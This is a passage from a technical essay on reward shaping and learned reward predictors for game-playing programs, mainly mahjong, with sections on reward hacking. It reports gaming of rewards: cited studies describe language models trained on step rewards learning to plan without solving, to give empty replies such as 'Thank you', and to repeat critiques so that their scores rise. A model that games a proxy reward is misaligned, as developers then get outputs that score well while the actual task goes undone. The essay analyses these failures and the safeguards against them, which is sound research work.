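| Records of the good demonstrator | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Records of the bad demonstrator | −23 | −42 | −19 |

Stability looks worthless in the good demonstrator's records and harmful in the bad demonstrator's. More records of the same kind would not help. To address this, the paper calculates an upper limit on the true value. For each action, it weights the recorded results by the fraction of the time the demonstrator chose that action, and assumes the best possible result for the rest of the time. With several sets of records, the lowest limit is the most informative.

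Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, adapted this method to simulated robots. They removed some sensor readings from the learner's observations, testing 18 combinations of robot and missing readings, and compared shaping with training without it. The average score was 0.85 times the unshaped learner's when the potentials came from ordinary offline value learning, and 1.29 times when they came from an approximate upper limit. The median improvement in the second case was only 9%, so a few large gains account for much of the average improvement.

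### Payout rules in the logs

A predictor also inherits the payout rules of the platform. Suppose a player who is certain of third place can instead take a gamble that leads to second place with probability $p$ and to last place otherwise. On the scale used here for a 7-dan player, third place is worth 0, so the gamble breaks even when

$$45p-135(1-p)=0,\qquad p=75\%.$$

At 10 dan, a player loses 180 points for finishing last, so a gamble from third place that will end in either second or last needs an 80% chance of success. In Tenhou's expert room, where second place earns only 30 points, a 7-dan player needs about 82%. If the rewards for adjacent places differed by equal amounts, 50% would be enough. A learner trained with a predictor based on one scale can therefore learn to refuse gambles that it should accept on another.

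A developer can easily fix part of this. The logs record every final placement, so the developer can recalculate the rewards on a new scale and retrain the predictor. A predictor that outputs the probabilities of the four placements doesn't need retraining, because the program can multiply those probabilities by any set of payouts. However, the recorded players chose their moves under the old rules. Players on Tenhou try hard to avoid last place, and their placements reflect this whichever scale the developer applies later.

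Mixing logs from different platforms is another option. *Mortal S42* adapted its program to Mahjong Soul, another online platform, using 134,497 games from there and the same number from Tenhou. The program's error in learning action values fell by 2.1% on unseen Mahjong Soul games and hardly changed on recent Tenhou games. The benefit for actual play is uncertain, because the program's results against its predecessor showed no clear gain in strength. An outcome predictor trained on mixed logs would also average the two platforms' continuation policies, and might describe neither group of players well unless the platform was one of its inputs.

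### Using demonstrations as hints

A learner can also keep the real game reward and use expert games only to decide what to try first. Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) do this in *Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration through Shaping*. Their potential is high for an action that a demonstrator took in a similar state:

$$\Phi(s,a)=\max_{(s_d,a)}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert s-s_d\rVert^2}{2\sigma}\Big),$$

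where $s_d$ ranges over the states in which the demonstrator chose action $a$, and $\sigma$ determines how similar the states must be. The potential is 1 for an exact match and falls toward 0 as the states become less alike. It records what the demonstrator did, not how well the game went afterwards, so it needs no continuation policy. Since the learner still receives the true reward, poor demonstrations can slow learning but do not change which policy is best.

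Brys and colleagues tested the method in a version of the video game *Super Mario Bros.* with four demonstrators, whose average scores ranged from 962 to 2,619 points. With a single demonstration from any of them, the shaped learner did at least as well as the other methods tested. In a pole-balancing task it also needed far fewer demonstrated steps. But with the longest demonstrations it did worse than methods that first summarise the demonstrator's policy, because it copied the random moves that made up 5% of the demonstration. In *Learning from demonstration for shaping through inverse reinforcement learning*, Suay, Brys and colleagues (2016) instead infer a reward function that would explain the demonstrator's behaviour and use it for shaping. They report faster learning and better final results than earlier methods in a maze and in the Mario game.

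### Refitting the predictor on self-play

The most direct remedy is to retrain the predictor on the learner's own games. In the gamble example, the new games would show that trailing positions are worth −20, and the learner would start to accept the gamble. The improvement argument then applies again, with the learner's current policy in place of the experts'.

Offline research has compared one such improvement with several. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) improves the recorded policy only once and stays close to it, which makes it possible to guarantee a minimum improvement. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022) proves that improving the policy several times can achieve more if the records leave enough room for improvement. Offline methods must estimate the value of each new policy from old records, whereas a self-play program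 can play more games.

These games take time to play, and predictions from a small batch are noisy. With a standard deviation of 84 points per game, 400 games from a position give a standard error of 4.2 points. Refitting after every small batch would make the predictor close to an ordinary critic, and it would gradually lose what it had learned about human opponents.

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) combines recorded positions with simulated play. Its first Diplomacy value model was inaccurate because it was trained on too few human games. The researchers therefore took positions from those games, had an imitation policy play on for four to eight phases, and trained a new model on the old model's estimates of the resulting positions. A mahjong program could similarly start from the standings in expert logs and let the current learner finish the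 games. The starting positions would be familiar, and the results would reflect the learner's own play.

But even a predictor trained on self-play may not help. Zou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *The Predictive–Optimization Gap in GuanDan Self-Play*, tested one in GuanDan, a Chinese card game between two teams of two. A match lasts about 12 rounds, in which the teams advance through levels. They trained the predictor on matches the starting program had played against itself, then kept it fixed during further training. The baseline program's rewards were the levels gained in each round plus the match result. The other version's rewards also included about twice the change in predicted win probability.

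| Training runs | Average change in wins minus losses per match | 95% interval | Runs with a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First five | +0.034 | −0.080 to +0.147 | 3 of 5 |
| Five further runs | −0.056 | −0.083 to −0.030 | 0 of 5 |

Zou and colleagues report −0.030 for all ten runs together, with an interval that includes zero. The averages in the table would give −0.011, so the combined figure probably uses a different evaluation of the first five runs. Neither figure shows a reliable benefit.

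In the best run, the program with the extra reward won 57.2% of 2,000 matches against its baseline counterpart. Anyone who had trained only that pair would have concluded that the method works. The comparison between RL-basic and RL-1 in Suphx seems to rest on one training run per agent, so it could be misleading in the same way.

Zou and colleagues mention that the fixed predictor may have become outdated as the program changed. But its errors were similar in successful and unsuccessful runs, so this does not explain why the runs differed. Each round's target also left out the later changes in prediction that would correct an error. The added term made up only about a tenth of the target, which already included the match result, so the experiment is weak evidence about programs, such as Suphx, that replace the game reward entirely.

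## How a learner can exploit a learned round reward

A program that trains on round rewards instead of the game reward uses a proxy reward, a measurable signal that stands in for the result its developers want. Reward hacking means raising the proxy without improving that result. A mahjong program would be doing this if its predicted rewards kept rising while its placements got worse.

### A formal definition

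Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, make the idea exact. Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the average game reward of a policy $\pi$, and $J_P(\pi)$ its average total proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_P(\pi)<J_P(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_R(\pi)>J_R(\pi').$$

A learner can exploit the proxy reward if some policy $\pi'$ earns more of it than another policy $\pi$ but plays worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy reward is unhackable with respect to the true reward.

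In their example, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no set of rooms earns more reward than another while being worth less to the owner. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because the robot then earns more for the attic than for the bedroom and kitchen, which together are worth more to the owner.

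Skalse and colleagues prove that once policies can also choose at random, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. For example, suppose a weighted coin toss before each game decides between the best policy and the worst. A third policy might earn as much true reward as choosing the best policy 60% of the time, but as much proxy reward as choosing it 80% of the time. Choosing the best policy 70% of the time would then earn more true reward than the third policy but less proxy reward, so the proxy is hackable.

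Round rewards meet even this standard if the learner adds them up to the end of the game and the last prediction is the real payout, because their total then differs from the game reward only by a constant. Training on single rounds does not guarantee this. However, Skalse and colleagues point out that a hackable reward may not lead to hacking, because the learner may never come across the policies that exploit it.

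*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a looser definition. It requires a proxy to correlate with the true reward in the situations a starting policy reaches, and it counts training as reward hacking if the trained policy earns less true reward than the starting policy. In the paper's traffic simulator, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times as long as people drive normally. A program trained to maximise average speed made its cars block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. By this definition, Suphx's round reward did not lead to hacking, because RL-1 was stronger than the imitation agent it started from.

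### Three different failures

A wrong prediction alone can make a round reward misleading to a learner. In the earlier example, option A looks better than B only because the predictor overrates the position A leads to.

A correct prediction can also mislead a learner that counts rewards only until the end of the round. The prediction may exactly match experts' average results from a trailing position, but a learner that does better than experts from there will never find that out, because it doesn't count what happens in later rounds.

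Training can also steer the learner toward positions that the predictor overrates. This can happen even if the predictor's errors average zero over the expert logs, because the learner's play changes which positions come up.

### How training selects for errors

A lucky draw raises the reward of one game, but its effect averages out over many games. The errors of a fixed predictor don't average out, because it makes the same error each time a position comes up. With more games, the learner's estimate therefore settles on the wrong value.

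Suppose a predictor overrates half of all positions by 8 points and underrates the other half by 8. As the program varies its play, some rounds end in overrated positions and earn 8 points too many. The policy gradient makes the discards in those rounds more likely, so the program reaches overrated positions more often. Rounds that end in underrated positions earn 8 points too few and become rarer. The predictor's average error on the positions the program reaches rises from zero toward 8, although the predictor has not changed.

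Choosing the best of many noisy predictions shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a learner compares several ways of playing a round. Their true values vary around zero with a standard deviation of 3, and the prediction errors are independent with a standard deviation of 4, so the predictions have a standard deviation of 5. If both are normally distributed, a formula from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gives the average true value behind a prediction of $x$:

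$$\mathbb{E}[\text{true value}\mid x]=\frac{3^2}{3^2+4^2}\,x=0.36\,x .$$

The other 64% of a high prediction is error. The last column of the table adds a second kind of mistake, in which one in a hundred ways of playing leads to an unfamiliar position that the predictor values at 25 but that is really worth −10.

| Ways compared | Highest prediction, on average | True value of that choice | True value with rare large errors |
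|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 4.5 | −4.7 |
| 1,000 | 16.2 | 5.8 | −10.0 |

If the errors in the learned reward are normally distributed, a wider search makes the learner more over-optimistic but still improves its play. A wider search makes play worse when the reward has rare large errors, because the search is more likely to include an option with such an error. Large errors are probably uncommon in mahjong predictions made between rounds, since the standings are simple and expert logs cover most of them. They are more likely when a network judges long texts or sequences of moves.

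### Over-optimised reward models

The best-measured examples come from language models. Developers often train them with a reward model, a network that predicts which of two responses people would prefer. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people, so that they could measure the "true" reward without asking people to judge each response. They then trained smaller reward models on the large model's choices. As they optimised responses against the smaller models, the true reward first rose and then fell.

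They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when a policy still behaves like the starting policy and grows as the two diverge. For picking the best of $n$ responses it is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or about 3.6 for $n=100$. With $d$ as its square root, the true reward from this method followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),$$

which peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$. Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall mostly to responses unlike those the reward model had learned from, which are the counterpart of the rare large errors in the table.

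Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add the amount of training data to this account. They prove that in a simplified model, the gain over the starting policy cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, $K$ the permitted KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons in the training data and $p$ the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation has nothing left to gain and may do harm. The limit set by the data grows very slowly. With $p=1$, raising $M$ from 600 to 300,000 raises it from about $3.8\sigma$ to $5.2\sigma$.

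The experiments used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people and trained models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on its choices. For the smallest model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted the highest true reward with an $R^2$ of 0.992, compared with 0.571 for linear growth in $M$. $\log M$ fitted almost as well, at 0.990, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. A mahjong predictor may get more from its data than the theory allows, because the theory assumes that the rewards of different responses are unrelated, while similar standings lead to similar results.

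### Step rewards in language-model training

Rewarding each step of a model's reasoning gives it more opportunities to exploit errors in the reward. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a judge on human ratings of individual steps in mathematical solutions, then used its scores as rewards. When they summed the scores in the usual way, training collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, the model's average result on five sets of problems had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. The model learned to plan without solving anything, because steps that only planned a solution earned high scores and steps that attempted one risked low scores.

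Cheng and colleagues then based the value of a solution on its lowest-scoring step. This prevented the early collapse, and the best saved version reached 49.3%. But around training step 270, the judge's scores rose while the number of correct answers fell sharply. The model had begun to give empty or irrelevant replies such as "Thank you." The judge's score for each step depends only on the text up to that point, so these replies received high scores even though nothing followed them.

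Adding a reward for correct final answers on a tenth of the problems kept training stable, and the result rose to 53.3%. But correct answers were not a complete safeguard. In another run, with step rewards given double weight, the model started producing long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer, and its accuracy collapsed within five updates.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a model that learned to write critiques. The model received a reward for matching points people had made. Late in training, it repeated the same critiques, which raised this reward while the reward for the final verdict fell.

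Step rewards can still work well. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a judge without any correct answers by having another model check each step 16 times and taking the majority verdict. After adding safeguards against exploitation, they used the judge's overall verdict on each solution as the reward. The resulting model averaged 47.4% on six sets of problems, compared with 43.9% for a model trained on correct answers. It led by only one problem on each of the two AIME contests, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

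### Instant points in Gin Rummy

Gin Rummy provides a closer comparison. In *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong*, Kelidari, Haghi and Salmani (2026) ran more than a hundred experiments with small programs that play the game. The two players each hold ten cards and, as in Indian Rummy, try to reduce their deadwood. A player with at most 10 points of deadwood may knock, which ends the round and normally scores the difference between the two players' deadwood. A player with no deadwood can declare gin for a bonus.

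To grade the programs, Kelidari and colleagues wrote a rule-based expert player that always finds the arrangement with the least deadwood and knocks as soon as it can. None of the programs trained against the expert or learned from its games, but the researchers used it to help choose which saved version of a program to keep. The trained programs beat a random player in over 99% of games and tied with copies of themselves, so neither comparison could show whether they were improving. The expert beat every trained program, winning 70 to 99% of games.

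One set of runs rewarded each move according to how well the play agreed with an evaluator over the next few moves. The program never learned to play with a horizon of two moves, and with a horizon of five it stopped improving after about 500,000 steps. Kelidari and colleagues conclude that it was "farming instant points instead of winning". This is plausible, but they do not show its rewards rising while its wins fell. The cause could be the short horizon, a faulty evaluator or both, and the two-move program may simply have had too weak a signal.

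Other changes to the reward did little harm. Their best program received a small bonus for reducing its deadwood, and it won 34.2% of its games against the expert, compared with about 30% for its predecessor. Ng and colleagues' guarantee did not cover this bonus because it was not a difference of potentials. The program also differed from its predecessor in several other ways, so the bonus may have helped, hurt or made no difference.

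A larger reward for gin changed the programs' style of play but not their strength. Against a random player, a program whose reward favoured gin declared it in 22% of games and won 98.3%, while one whose reward favoured knocking knocked in 97% of games and won 99.4%. Against the expert, programs declared gin in under 1% of games, even when the reward for gin was three times the reward for knocking. Waiting for gin is a losing strategy against a strong opponent. When Kelidari and colleagues made the expert wait for gin, its win rate against their earlier best program fell from 70% to 15%. A distorted reward may therefore look harmless if the opponents are too weak to exploit the play it encourages.

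### Comparing the safeguards

No single safeguard in the table fully solves all three problems without a cost.

| Safeguard | Wrong prediction | Horizon too short | Learner seeks out errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the real payout as the last prediction | Corrects the last round | No effect | Protects the last round |
| Also sum rewards to the end of the game | Errors cancel | Solves it | Errors bring no lasting gain |
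| Judge progress by final results | Can reveal it | Can reveal it | Can reveal it |
| Refit the predictor on new games | Corrects familiar positions | Partly helps | Removes old errors, may add new ones |
| Use several predictors | Reduces errors they do not share | No effect | Reduces errors they do not share |
| Limit drift from the starting policy | No effect in familiar positions | No effect | Avoids unfamiliar positions |

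Summing round rewards cancels prediction errors, as described earlier, but adds noise. The collapse that Cheng and colleagues saw under summed rewards is consistent with this, because their rewards were separate scores rather than changes in a prediction. No later reward cancelled the reward for a step that only looked good. Summing also gives no protection if the last potential is wrong, which may explain the poor play in Yahtzee under strong shaping.

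Real final results are informative only against fixed opponents, because four copies of a mahjong program always average a game reward of exactly 0, however well or badly they play. Against fixed opponents, comparing two versions with a standard error of one point takes about 14,000 games per version. Developers can use such tests to stop training in time. In nine of Kelidari and colleagues' runs, the best saved version beat the last by 2.5 percentage points on average. But picking the best of many test results also selects for luck, so the chosen version needs to be tested again on fresh games.

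Refitting the reward on self-play corrects it at the positions that the learner has started to exploit. Gao and colleagues calculate that refitting a reward model $k$ times during training adds about $\beta d\log k$ to the true reward, if their formula for reinforcement learning holds in each stage. But refitting does not reduce the part of the loss that comes from selecting ordinary noise, because each new model has its own noise. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) guarantees that, under its assumptions, one way of correcting a reward with feedback produces a reward whose best policy is at least as good as a reference policy.

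Averaging several predictors helps only to the extent that their errors differ. In the example with 100 ways of playing, averaging five predictors with independent errors would raise the true value of the choice from 4.5 to 6.5. If their errors had a correlation of 0.75, it would rise only to 4.8. Predictors trained on the same expert logs share any error that comes from the experts' way of playing. Aouad and colleagues cite work on language models by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), who found that such ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

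Limits on drift work best if they apply to the situations a policy reaches, not only to its actions. Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two kinds of limit in several simulations. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, with the glucose and traffic scores in thousands. Higher is better.

| Training | Glucose control | Pandemic control | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | −72.6 | −12.26 | −2.28 |
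| Proxy, no limit | −599.0 | −29.57 | −57.38 |
| Proxy, limit on actions | −74.8 | −12.29 | −1.29 |
| Proxy, limit on situations and actions | −47.6 | −11.17 | −1.15 |
| True reward | −43.4 | −2.65 | −0.93 |

In glucose control, the limit on actions prevented the collapse but did not improve on the starting policy. Giving slightly less insulin each time hardly changes the individual actions but eventually leads to dangerous glucose levels, so it is hard to find a limit on actions that prevents this but still allows improvement. Limiting the situations as well raised the score far above the starting policy's. In pandemic control, however, this gave only about a tenth of the improvement from training on the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues reported each method's results at its best strength, which a developer can identify only by measuring the true reward.

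*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead limits the direction in which training can change the network's weights. In experiments on mathematical reasoning, this delayed the model's use of shortcuts.

### Does the final score expose the fault?

One can object that games are a poor example of reward hacking because the true score is always available. Gao and colleagues needed an artificial substitute for human judgement because real judgements are expensive, whereas a mahjong simulator gives the exact payout after every game. If a program's predicted rewards rise while its placements get worse, the game results will soon reveal the problem.

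The objection is convincing for large failures. A learner that ended up 36 points a game below the experts, the worst case calculated earlier for a ten-round game, would stand out after a few hundred games against fixed opponents. Smaller losses are harder to detect. A program can also improve steadily and still end up weaker than it would have been with a better reward. The developers couldn't tell this from its scores alone. They would have to train another program with a different reward, and repeat the training several times.

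Even a clear drop in the final score does not show which round the predictor got wrong, and finding that round is the original credit assignment problem again. The score is more useful during training. When it is used as the last prediction in a sum over the whole game, it corrects the earlier errors without anyone having to find them.
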